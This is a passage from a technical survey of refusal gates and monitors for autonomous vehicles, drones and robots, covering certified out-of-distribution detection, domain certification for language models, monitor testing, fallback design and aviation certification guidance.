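Their fully trained model had a guaranteed score of at least 97% on all four unfamiliar test sets when the familiar data were photographs of house numbers and the changes were no larger than 0.03. The guarantee was weaker when the familiar data were photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. With changes of up to 0.01, the version they considered the best compromise had a guaranteed score of between 38% and 55% on three sets of unfamiliar photographs. A standard detector had no guarantee, and the alterations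 they tried reduced its score to between 4% and 20%.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved the proof into a small separate gate. Their system, ProoD, combines the gate's estimate $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ that an image is familiar with an ordinary classifier's probabilities for $K$ classes:

$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - p_{\text{in}}(x)}{K}$$

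If interval bound propagation proves that $p_{\text{in}}$ stays below 0.2 and there are ten classes, the final confidence stays below $0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28$, whatever the classifier outputs. The classifier can therefore be any size, and ProoD kept about 95% accuracy on the ten-class task.

The results are much worse when measured at a threshold, which a gate needs in use. The table shows false acceptance rates when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, which are photographs of nine kinds of animals.

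| Unfamiliar images | Flowers | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone, unaltered | 59% | 51% | 52% |
| Gate alone, proven limit for changes up to 0.01 | 65% | 68% | 64% |
| Whole system, unaltered | 19% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Whole system, proven limit for changes up to 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The whole system detects unaltered aircraft and cars almost perfectly but has no guarantee at this threshold. Its guaranteed detection scores of 57% to 67% on the same images look better because they average over all thresholds, including ones that refuse many familiar images. Tighter proofs would barely improve the gate's guarantee, because Meinke and colleagues found alterations that raised its false acceptance rates to within two percentage points of the proven limits.

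They also retested two defences without proofs. The developers had reported nearly perfect detection for changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. In the new tests, three of the four published models had almost no resistance even to changes of 0.01.

This history is a reason to be cautious about newer results that lack proofs. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) score many noisy copies of an image and take the median. If the median is high enough, they raise the final score when the copies' scores are close together, because scores of unfamiliar images tend to vary more. Their method beat earlier ones by up to 40 percentage points on altered images, but this result covers only the alterations they tested.

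Averaging over noise can also provide a proof. If a score between 0 and 1 has an average of $p$ under normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, moving the input by a Euclidean distance $r$ can raise the average to at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $p = 0.1$, the limit is 0.22 at a distance of $\sigma/2$ and 0.39 at a distance of $\sigma$. This works for any network, but it is expensive. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. They report a guaranteed score of 89% on the ten-class task, compared with 52% for ProoD. But they give the lowest possible score to images they could not certify, which counts those unfamiliar images as detected, and the certified distance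 varies from image to image. With a fixed limit of 0.01 per pixel value, both systems guarantee about 60%.

The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input because it bounds an average over inputs. The paper concerns classifiers, but the argument also works for a gate calibrated on noisy hazards. To keep false acceptances at or below 1% after any alteration of size $\sigma$, engineers would calibrate the gate to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.01) - 1)$, or about 0.044%. That takes about 2,300 hazards, compared with 99 for calibrating to 1%. The gate must also draw its noise after the input is altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise proposes less demanding certificates that hold on average instead of for each input.

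### Domain certification for language models

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid judging the input at all. They want to keep a chatbot on one subject, such as medicine, however a user words the prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, compares two language models:

1. A large general model $L$ writes a response $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. A small guide model $G$, which has learned only from in-domain text, computes the probability of $y$ without seeing the prompt.
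3. VALID returns the response if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where $N$ is the response's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and $k$ is a setting. Otherwise it starts again, and after $T$ failed attempts it refuses.

The probability that the combined system $M$ returns a particular response is then at most

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$$

On each attempt, $L$ proposes $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and VALID returns it only if that probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the probability of returning $y$ is therefore at most $T \cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$. This bound does not depend on the prompt $x$, so no wording can raise it.

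Suppose $k = 5$, $T = 1$ and the response has 20 tokens. If $G$ gives each token of an off-topic response a probability of $2^{-10}$ (about one in a thousand), the bound is $2^{100} \times 2^{-200}$, or about $10^{-30}$. If $G$ gives each token of a medical response a probability of 1/16, the bound is above 1, so it restricts nothing, as intended.

The bound applies to one exact response at a time. If there are a trillion ways to phrase an off-topic answer and each has a probability of at most $10^{-10}$, the bound on their total probability is 100, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Emde and colleagues cannot compute the total over all off-topic responses, so they report the largest bound in a finite test set.

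In their medical test, $L$ had 8 billion parameters and $G$ had 184 million. Bounding every off-topic test response at $10^{-5}$ required refusing 15% of the in-domain responses. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at a bound of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* that the certificate is only as good as $G$, which learns language from scratch from a limited set of texts. When they used real chatbot conversations as the off-topic data, VALID had to refuse more than half of the valid medical responses to get any bound below 1. In their version of the PubMedQA test, VALID scored 31.8% at $10^{-5}$ and 0.4% at $10^{-10}$.

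They instead start from a pretrained guide model and train it on both medical and off-topic responses. Their best version scored 72.4% at both levels, compared with 72.5% without a certificate, so large losses are not inevitable. But this guide needs off-topic examples, which are easy to collect from general chat logs. Engineers have no comparable supply of examples of hazards for a vehicle.

VALID's guarantee holds for every prompt because the guide model never reads the prompt. A gate in front of a planner lacks this protection because it has to read the input, which someone may have altered. Checking plans with a guide model that ignores the sensors would not solve this, because the same plan can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Both papers point out that "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to a question about showering, and the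 guide model cannot distinguish the two cases without the question. Similarly, "continue at 40 km/h" is an ordinary plan on a dry street and a dangerous one on a flooded street. Off-topic text usually reveals its subject, but nothing in this plan shows that the street is flooded.

### Which disturbances the proofs cover

The proofs cover changes that engineers can write as a range of numbers, and these changes can be fairly large if they follow a simple pattern. Suppose brighter light raises both inputs to the one-neuron gate by the same amount. The weights of 2 and −1 partly cancel, so the score rises by only that amount, and the certificate holds for any rise below 0.4 instead of 0.133.

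The limits of 0.01 to 0.03 for arbitrary changes to photographs are smaller than many everyday changes, such as the sunshine or the fallen cable in the earlier camera example.

Even within the stated range, a proof may not hold for the software on the vehicle, because computers round numbers. In standard double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit such differences and misled every verifier they tested. An honest developer's network is unlikely to behave this way, but an assessor cannot assume that a supplier's network doesn't.

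A flooded street can't be described as a range of pixel changes, because depth, reflections and viewing angle vary together, and nobody has a formula that produces every image of a flooded street without also producing images of passable ones. A certificate around one photograph of a flood covers only that photograph and its near-copies. The next flood will almost certainly fall outside that set, as will the first electric scooter to appear on the town's streets, and the certificate puts no limit on the gate's score for either.

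## How is a refusal mechanism tested before deployment?

Engineers test a refusal mechanism in two stages. First they run it on recorded situations they did not use to build it, and count its false refusals and false acceptances for each kind of situation. Then they connect it to the planner and the fallback, usually in a simulator, and count collisions and unfinished journeys. The second stage is necessary because a mechanism that detects danger well can still leave the vehicle stranded or cause a different accident.

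In this section, "out-of-domain" means outside the training distribution. Some tests instead judge the refusal mechanism by whether it refuses inputs that the model gets wrong.

### What to settle before the test

Engineers must fix the threshold before anyone looks at the test results. If they run the delivery vehicle's gate on 20 flooded streets and then set the threshold just low enough to refuse all 20, they could report a false acceptance rate of zero. But a new flooded street, if it is exchangeable with those 20, has a 1 in 21 chance of looking more familiar than any of them, so the expected false acceptance rate is about 5%.

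The data should be split into training and test sets by place or journey. If one video frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the test frame will closely resemble one the gate was trained on, and the test will understate false refusals.

Margins of error depend on the number of places too. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained monitors to predict whether a planner's chosen path would end in a collision. One of their data sets has 28,025 samples from only 14 driving scenes, so they calculated margins of error by resampling whole scenes. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their best monitor beat a simple rule by 7.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.9 to 14.4. Treating the samples as independent would have made the interval far narrower and the result look conclusive.

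The out-of-domain test cases should include several kinds, some of which engineers did not use to fit the boundary or choose the score. If engineers shrank the boundary to exclude recorded floods, a test on more floods can show that this change worked, but not that the mechanism will refuse when it encounters fallen cables.

The test should also include a simple baseline. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for monitors that use a driving model's internal features. It compares a monitor that uses only the model's outputs with the same monitor given the internal features as well, to determine whether those features improve it.

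### When almost every refusal is wrong

Suppose a vehicle meets a million situations, of which 100 are out-of-domain. Its refusal mechanism detects 95% of those and has a false refusal rate of 1%. It therefore refuses 95 out-of-domain situations and accepts 5, but it also refuses 9,999 of the 999,900 in-domain ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 refusals, or 0.9%, are correct.

On a test set with equal numbers of acceptable and out-of-domain cases, 99% of the same gate's refusals would be right. The two error rates are the same in both settings, so engineers should take those rates from the test and can then combine them with an estimate of how common hazards are on the road.

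The false refusal rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the refusals to be right. Many published results use a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar cases, which would wrongly refuse about 50,000 cases in the million.

The 9,999 wrong refusals may be tolerable if the vehicle only slows down for a second each time, but they may not be if it stops in traffic. The gate prevents at most 95 accidents, even if every flood would have caused one. If the vehicle stops, the gate would do more harm than good if more than about 1 in 105 needless stops caused an accident as serious as driving into a flood.

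Wrong refusals also tend to occur in consecutive frames, so it helps to count separate alarms as well as frames. Xiong and colleagues did this for four planners on recordings of real driving, looking for episodes in which the planner's path would have come within a metre of another road user. At one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor detected 34% to 54% of these episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. A usable vehicle might need a rate closer to one per hour, but they could not measure detection at that rate because the test recordings contained only 50 minutes of driving.

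### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Their operational design domain (ODD) includes a cone of permitted approaches, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, with limits on the aircraft's path and tilt. They kept the 7,868 of 12,212 synthetic training images that were inside the cone and split them by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, and some of these images were outside the ODD.

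An image had to pass three monitors in series:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the cone. The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the data set has no weather records, so the monitor could not check that.
- The OOD monitor measured the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It refused the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
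- The OMS monitor read values from the network's last layer before the output. It drew boxes around the values from correct training detections and refused images whose values fell outside them. Guérin and colleagues had found that leaving out incorrect training examples raised the average share of errors caught by such a monitor from 75% to 77%.

The network counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or marked a false one. A mark was correct only if its overlap with the true runway box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. The results use three measures, each a share of all test images. The safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitors refused. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitors accepted, and the availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitors refused.

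The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so the safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to 20.2%. The last two columns below, calculated from the published figures, show the percentage refused among the images the network got wrong and among those it got right.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images refused | Correct images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
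| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37% | 34% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 25% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors halved the residual hazard but refused 41% of all images. A monitor that refused images at random would have equal figures in the last two columns, and the ODD and OOD monitors nearly do. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors.

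For the ODD monitor, this is partly because of how wrong refusals are defined. The monitor is supposed to refuse images from outside the cone even when the network gets them right, but the availability cost counts those refusals as wrong.

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors. They would have caught about 51% if they had caught errors independently of each other, and 63% if they had caught entirely different errors, so they overlapped about as much as unrelated monitors would. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors are complementary, but this is weaker evidence for that than their comparison suggests, which is that the gains from combining the monitors nearly match the sum of the separate gains.

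In a second experiment, they altered the test images in five ways (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and random noise), each at three levels of severity, to make 15 altered copies of the test set. The ODD monitor could not detect the changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The table shows five of the 15 cases, and each figure is a share of all images.

| Alteration | Wrong, no monitor | Wrong and accepted, OOD monitor | Correct but refused, OOD monitor | Wrong and accepted, OMS monitor |
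|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, large | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% |
| Fog, small | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
| Fog, large | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |

Averaged over all 15 cases, the OOD monitor cut the residual hazard from 41% to 7%, but the results varied widely. In six cases, it accepted no errors because it refused practically every image. With medium frosted blur, it refused only 16% of the images the model got wrong and 22% of those it got right, which is worse than refusing at random. The average is therefore not useful to an operator who expects that kind of blur, perhaps from ice on the lens.

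Dario and colleagues accept a high refusal rate on altered images because such conditions are rare. But they conclude that the monitors, at their current availability, are not ready for safety-critical systems.

### Should the test score unfamiliarity or errors?

Guérin and colleagues object to scoring a monitor by the unfamiliar inputs it detects, because even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss many of a classifier's errors. They also compared six monitors on 54 combinations of data set and network, and found that the best-looking monitor depended on whether they counted the unfamiliar images or the classifier errors each one caught. One monitor was clearly the most cautious when they counted errors but not when they counted unfamiliar images, so a team that chose its monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images could easily choose the wrong one.

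Li and colleagues argue that many popular detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. Some use a classifier's uncertainty, which reflects how hard it is to choose between the known labels. A familiar but ambiguous image can therefore trigger a refusal, while a classifier trained only on cars and trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence.

A planner's uncertainty can be a poor predictor of its errors. Xiong and colleagues ran a planner several times with random parts of its network switched off and measured how much the planned path varied. In simulated dangerous situations, this variation scored 50.4 at predicting collisions, when random guessing would score 50. A monitor trained on examples of colliding plans scored 87.2.

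The usual reply is that checks for unfamiliar inputs and checks for errors serve different purposes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes gaps in the data from gaps in the model, such as a traffic sign that is in the data but that the model failed to learn. A comparison with the data may reveal the first kind of gap, but only a check on the model's behaviour can help with the sign. Wang and colleagues take a similar view, but their test cannot settle the dispute because it counts every unfamiliar scene as unsafe.

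The runway results support each side under different conditions. On the unaltered images, the OOD monitor was barely better than chance at finding errors, as Guérin and colleagues would expect. Under heavy noise, the OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors, while the OOD monitor refused every image. The OMS monitor depends on the network's features, which the noise also disrupted.

When engineers can label the planner's errors, they should score the gate by how well it detects them, since an unfamiliar street that the planner handles well is not a hazard. But a good score applies only to the conditions in the test. Refusing unfamiliar inputs is a precaution for conditions in which nobody could measure the planner's errors, though it reduces availability. A test should therefore report both the share of errors the gate accepts and the share of each kind of unfamiliar input it accepts.

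### Does refusing prevent collisions?

Xiong and colleagues also let their monitor control the brakes. They attached it to UniAD, a planner that turns camera images into a path, and ran both in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates new camera images from real recordings as the simulated car moves. The monitor uses UniAD's internal features, planned path and predictions of where other road users will go, so it checks the plan after UniAD has made it. The car braked to a standstill at the first alarm.

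They set each threshold on scenes used for neither training nor testing, then simulated each of 20 situations 50 times. The baseline was a hand-written rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted paths of other road users. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Other road user | No monitor | Hand-written rule | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
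| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

This is good evidence that an alarm can come early enough to prevent a collision. Most of the improvement over the rule was in head-on situations, and even there the car collided in more than half of the runs. But every situation in this test was dangerous, so the test didn't penalize needless braking, and a car that braked at the start of every run might also have done well.

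A fairer test also counts completed routes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) includes a simulated test on 160 routes, half of them with unusual events. One monitor slowed the car when the scores of its candidate plans suggested uncertainty. With this monitor, the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63.8% to 46.3% overall, and from 52.5% to 32.5% on the unusual routes. In a separate comparison, a rule-based check on each plan cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but also lowered the success rate slightly, from 63.4% to 60.0%. Adding better scene information and a way to plan around obstacles raised the success rate to 83.4%, with 0.145 collisions per route.

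Seo and colleagues' tests on a block-pulling robot show the same problem. Their filter allowed slightly fewer failures with one alternative measure of uncertainty than with their preferred measure (18% against 20%), so ranking by failures alone would have favored the alternative. But with the alternative, the robot ran out of time in 28% of trials and completed the task safely in only 54%, compared with 72% with the preferred measure and 58% without any filter.

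Braking can also replace one accident with another. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports 35 simulated scenes in which a car without emergency braking caused a collision. With braking, the car still caused a collision in 9 of these scenes, and another vehicle hit it from behind in 11. In 65 other scenes, the car drove perfectly without emergency braking, but adding it led the car to cause a collision in 3 of them. Whether a rear-end collision is an improvement depends on the speeds, so a test should record the severity of collisions as well as their number.

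A reduction in collisions may also come from driving more slowly. *TRACE* (2026) checks for this with a robot that follows a moving target. Slowing the robot all the time reduced collisions, but the robot followed its target less well. The learned gate lowered the collision rate by 3.28 points. A simple rule that intervened about as often, whenever the target was close, lowered it by 0.68 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The timing of the gate's interventions therefore seems to have mattered. In a version that used a learned detector, however, the gate's effect was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

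## What must the rest of the system supply, and what do certifiers ask for?

A refusal protects a vehicle only if the fallback still works from the vehicle's position and speed when the gate refuses. The rest of the system must supply a working fallback, the sensors and brakes that the fallback needs, and a check that the vehicle never goes where the fallback cannot save it. Certifiers in aviation and road transport ask developers to define the conditions of use, and most ask for some way to detect when those conditions no longer hold. None of the published standards and regulations described below sets a maximum rate of missed refusals.

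In this section, "out-of-domain" means outside the operational design domain (ODD), because certifiers work with the ODD.

### Refusing while there is still room to stop

Suppose the delivery vehicle travels at 40 km/h and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs about 12 metres to stop. If the gate correctly refuses a flooded street 10 metres before the water, the vehicle still enters the water at about 17 km/h.

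Mootz and colleagues use a definition that captures this problem. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of failures, such as being in the water. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of safe resting states, in which the backup controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely. Starting from a state $x_0 = x$, let the backup controller drive for $H$ steps. The recoverable set contains every state from which this works:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : x_0, \dots, x_H \notin \mathcal{F},\ x_H \in \mathcal{T}\}$$

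If the only danger is the water ahead and the backup controller brakes in a straight line, $\mathcal{C}$ consists of the states in which the water is farther away than the stopping distance $v^2/2a$. Where the vehicle stops also matters. A standstill on a railway crossing does not belong in $\mathcal{T}$, because a train may come.

A bound on false acceptances then becomes a bound on leaving $\mathcal{C}$. Suppose the vehicle is in $\mathcal{C}$ and the planner proposes an action.

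1. If the gate refuses, the backup controller takes one step. The rest of its path is the same safe path as before without the first step, so the vehicle is still in $\mathcal{C}$.
2. If the gate accepts an action that leads to another state in $\mathcal{C}$, the vehicle is still in $\mathcal{C}$ by definition.
3. The vehicle can therefore leave $\mathcal{C}$ only if the gate accepts an action that leads outside it. Mootz and colleagues call such an action a hazard, and calibration on held-out hazards limits the chance of accepting one to $\delta$.

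The chance of leaving $\mathcal{C}$ in one step is therefore at most $\delta$, and usually much lower because most proposals are not hazards. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a hazard, the gate accepts 2% of hazards, and the vehicle makes one decision per second. The vehicle then has a 0.002% chance of leaving $\mathcal{C}$ at each decision, or about 7% per hour if the decisions are independent. Leaving $\mathcal{C}$ does not always cause an accident, but the backup controller may then fail to prevent one.

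The argument assumes that the vehicle starts in $\mathcal{C}$ and that the backup controller performs as it did when engineers labelled the hazards. If worn brakes or a wet road halve the braking force, the stopping distance doubles to about 25 metres. Some actions that engineers labelled safe are then hazards, and the calibration no longer covers them. A change to the brakes can therefore invalidate the gate's certificate even if the gate is unchanged.

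The fallback may also need the sensor that caused the refusal. If mud on the camera makes the gate refuse, a fallback that uses the same camera to find the roadside may steer badly. Braking in a straight line needs no camera, but it may leave the vehicle in a traffic lane.

Handing over to a person takes time. If a remote operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a vehicle moving at 40 km/h travels another 111 metres before the operator takes over, unless something else slows it down first. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, warns in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the role must include workable alerts, training, override and recovery.

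### Preparing a fallback in advance

A drone over a city must land before it can switch off, and the right place to land depends on what is below. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that finds such places before the drone needs them. Large vision and language models can judge whether a roof looks suitable, but they take seconds to answer, so FORTRESS queries them during normal flight and stores the answers.

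1. **Places to go.** Engineers describe a kind of refuge in words, such as "empty flat roofs". A vision-language model marks matching points in the camera image, and software converts them to positions in space.
2. **Things to avoid.** A language model lists about ten general dangers, such as high temperature or nearby people. Another model turns descriptions of scenes into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings lie close together. Conformal calibration on descriptions of safe scenes then sets how close to each danger a description may come.
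3. **A path.** When a separate monitor raises the alarm, a motion planner looks for a path to a stored refuge that avoids obstacles and dangerous places. If it finds none, it tries another refuge.

On the drone's small onboard computer, checking for dangers took about 0.01 seconds and finding a path took 1.3 seconds on average. The steps done in advance took at least 13 seconds in total. At 40 km/h, a vehicle covers 14 metres in 1.3 seconds, and more than 160 metres if it also has to do the advance steps after the alarm. Even 14 metres is more than the stopping distance in the earlier example, so a road vehicle, which can't hover as a drone can, would have to start braking while it looks for a path.

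Ganai and colleagues used balanced accuracy to measure how well the second step separates dangerous descriptions from safe ones. This is the average of the share of dangerous descriptions flagged and the share of safe ones passed. The best versions scored 0.97 on invented scenes for boats, 0.90 on invented scenes for road vehicles, and 0.90 on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. Reasoning models asked directly, a much slower method, scored at most 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87 on the same tests.

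These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the embedding model that did best in that setting. On the robot data, two others scored only 0.66 and 0.73. Balanced accuracy also weights both kinds of error equally, while a fallback needs above all to avoid missing dangers. The best version missed 18% of dangerous descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones, while one reasoning model missed none and wrongly flagged 30%. A drone choosing among twenty roofs can wrongly reject six and still land safely, but it must not land on a burning one. Because the thresholds are set using only safe descriptions, the calibration limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed dangers.

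In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS produced successful and safe plans more often than two earlier methods, and it also worked on a real drone. It assumes that refuges do not move and that keeping a fixed distance from each danger is enough, so it could not yet plan a merge into moving traffic.

### Three sources of risk

A gate and its fallback can cause harm in three ways: the gate misses a refusal, the fallback fails after a correct refusal, or a needless stop causes an accident. If a share $q$ of situations is out-of-domain, the risk per situation is

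$$R = q\,\beta\,h + q\,(1-\beta)\,\varphi + (1-q)\,\alpha\,s$$

where $\beta$ is the false acceptance rate and $\alpha$ the false refusal rate. The other three symbols are chances of an accident: $h$ when the planner handles an out-of-domain situation, $\varphi$ when the fallback does, and $s$ when the vehicle stops for no reason. (The planner's ordinary mistakes inside the domain come on top.)

In the earlier example, 100 of a million situations are out-of-domain. The gate misses 5% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. Suppose every missed refusal causes an accident, the fallback fails 2% of the time, and one needless stop in 1,000 causes an accident. The table compares this design with two modified versions.

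| Accidents per million situations | Missed refusals | Failed fallbacks | Needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 5.0 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| Stricter gate ($\beta$ = 1%, $\alpha$ = 5%) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| Better fallback ($\varphi$ = 0.5%, $s$ = 0.02%) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |

The stricter gate has a much better false acceptance rate but causes three times as many accidents. Improving the fallback helps more here, and it needs no examples of unknown hazards. For instance, stopping at the kerb instead of in the lane would lower $s$.

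*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a safety analysis has to cover harm from a system that does exactly what its designers intended. Needless stops are an example, since a gate that meets a 1% limit on false refusals can still cause most of the accidents.

The formula also suggests that one threshold for all places is a mistake. If the chance that the present situation is out-of-domain is $p$, refusing is the safer choice when

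$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{s}{h-\varphi}$$

With the original design's figures, the vehicle should refuse once $p$ exceeds about 1 in 1,000. On a fast road, where perhaps 5% of needless stops cause an accident and the fallback fails 20% of the time, it should refuse only above about 1 in 17. If the fallback is as dangerous as the planner, refusing never helps. Applying this rule exactly would require a gate that outputs real probabilities, and building one requires knowing how common hazards are. But for places where stopping is dangerous, engineers can set different thresholds or choose milder responses, such as slowing down.

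### Who checks the gate?

If the planner needs a gate because it may fail on unfamiliar inputs, a learned gate seems to need its own gate for the same reason, and so on without end.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks for an ODD for each learned component and for a monitor that checks whether the inputs stay inside it. A learned gate would therefore need its own ODD, evidence and monitor. That ODD might specify a clean camera, normal exposure and an encoder trained on this type of camera.

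The most common reply is to end the chain with a simple check that needs no training. A rule can refuse whenever the image is too dark, the satellite position is outside the mapped town, or the camera and the wheels give different speeds for the vehicle. Engineers can verify such rules by conventional means. This would also partly address pilots' concerns. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association considers "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can follow, unsuitable.

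But rules cover only the cases somebody thought to list, and they may depend on learned components. For example, if a neural network estimates water depth from a camera image, even the simple rule "refuse if the water is deeper than 10 cm" is only as reliable as that network.

An independent sensor avoids that dependence. Mootz and colleagues prove that a second encoder can recover information the first one discarded, but not information the sensors never captured. For example, when muddy water hides the road surface, another network given the same image can't measure the water's depth, but a water sensor under the bumper can.

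Engineers can easily overstate how independent two safeguards are. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts 5% of floods and the water sensor misses 10%. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.5% of floods. But if the gate fails mostly in heavy storms, which also clog the sensor, both might fail in 4%. Without assuming independence, engineers can guarantee only that both fail in at most 5% of floods, the gate's own failure rate. They therefore have to test the two together on the same floods.

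Running the rules first narrows the learned gate's task. If a temperature check has already excluded snow and a position check has excluded other towns, developers need evidence about the gate only for other conditions. But the remaining hazards include all the ones nobody listed, which are the reason for having a learned gate.

For known hazards, I think the regress is less damaging than it first appears, because a safety case requires low total risk rather than an infallible last component. Two layers may be enough if engineers have measured their joint miss rate.

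 For a hazard that nobody has listed, no layer has a measured miss rate, and adding more learned layers does not supply one.

### Contracts between layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes dividing the evidence among three layers. The architecture is meant for agents built on large language models, but its middle layer acts as a gate. Each layer has a contract that states what the layer assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, and the probability that the guarantee holds. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

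Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the user's instructions and the home's policies, before any check of the surroundings. The second checks whether present conditions are inside the ODD. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows a dim corridor at reduced speed. If conditions get worse, it restricts the plan, brings the robot to a safe stop or calls a person. The third layer controls the robot's movement and stops it if someone steps in its way.

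They argue that no single check can replace the three, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A user's instruction is available before the robot looks at the corridor, and the corridor's state is available before the robot moves. The system is safe if all three guarantees hold, which has the probability

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O \mid U} \cdot p_{F \mid OU}$$

Here $p_U$ is the probability that the first guarantee holds, $p_{O \mid U}$ the probability that the second holds given the first, and $p_{F \mid OU}$ the probability that the third holds given both. If each is 99%, the result is about 97%. The formula does not assume that the guarantees are independent, but it does require estimates of the conditional probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating them as an open problem because successive steps of an agent depend on each other. The probabilities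 must also be estimated again if the language model is replaced.

Another of their formulas is wrong. It starts from a simple lower bound, 1 minus the sum of the three failure probabilities, and adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time and all three always fail together. The system is then safe 99% of the time, but the formula gives a lower bound of 100%. An assessor should use the simple bound, which gives 97%, or the product above.

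In the three-layer design, every layer must succeed, so failures do less harm when they coincide than when they occur separately, but coinciding failures are the worst case for a gate, which exists to catch the planner's failures. If the planner mishandles 1% of situations and the gate accepts 5% of those, 0.05% of all situations are both mishandled and accepted. If a fault in a shared encoder causes both errors, that share can rise to the full 1%.

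### What aviation certifiers ask

EASA's most developed published guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It is meant for early applicants and is not yet law. It distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the more detailed ODD of each learned component. The ODD lists the operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and how they depend on one another.

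Including the distribution makes this definition stricter than a list of permitted conditions. Suppose a landing aid is permitted to operate in visibility between 1 and 10 km, and its developers expect 3% of landings to be below 2 km. In an unusually foggy winter, that share might rise to 30%. Each landing would still be within the permitted range, but the landings as a group would not match the distribution in the ODD.

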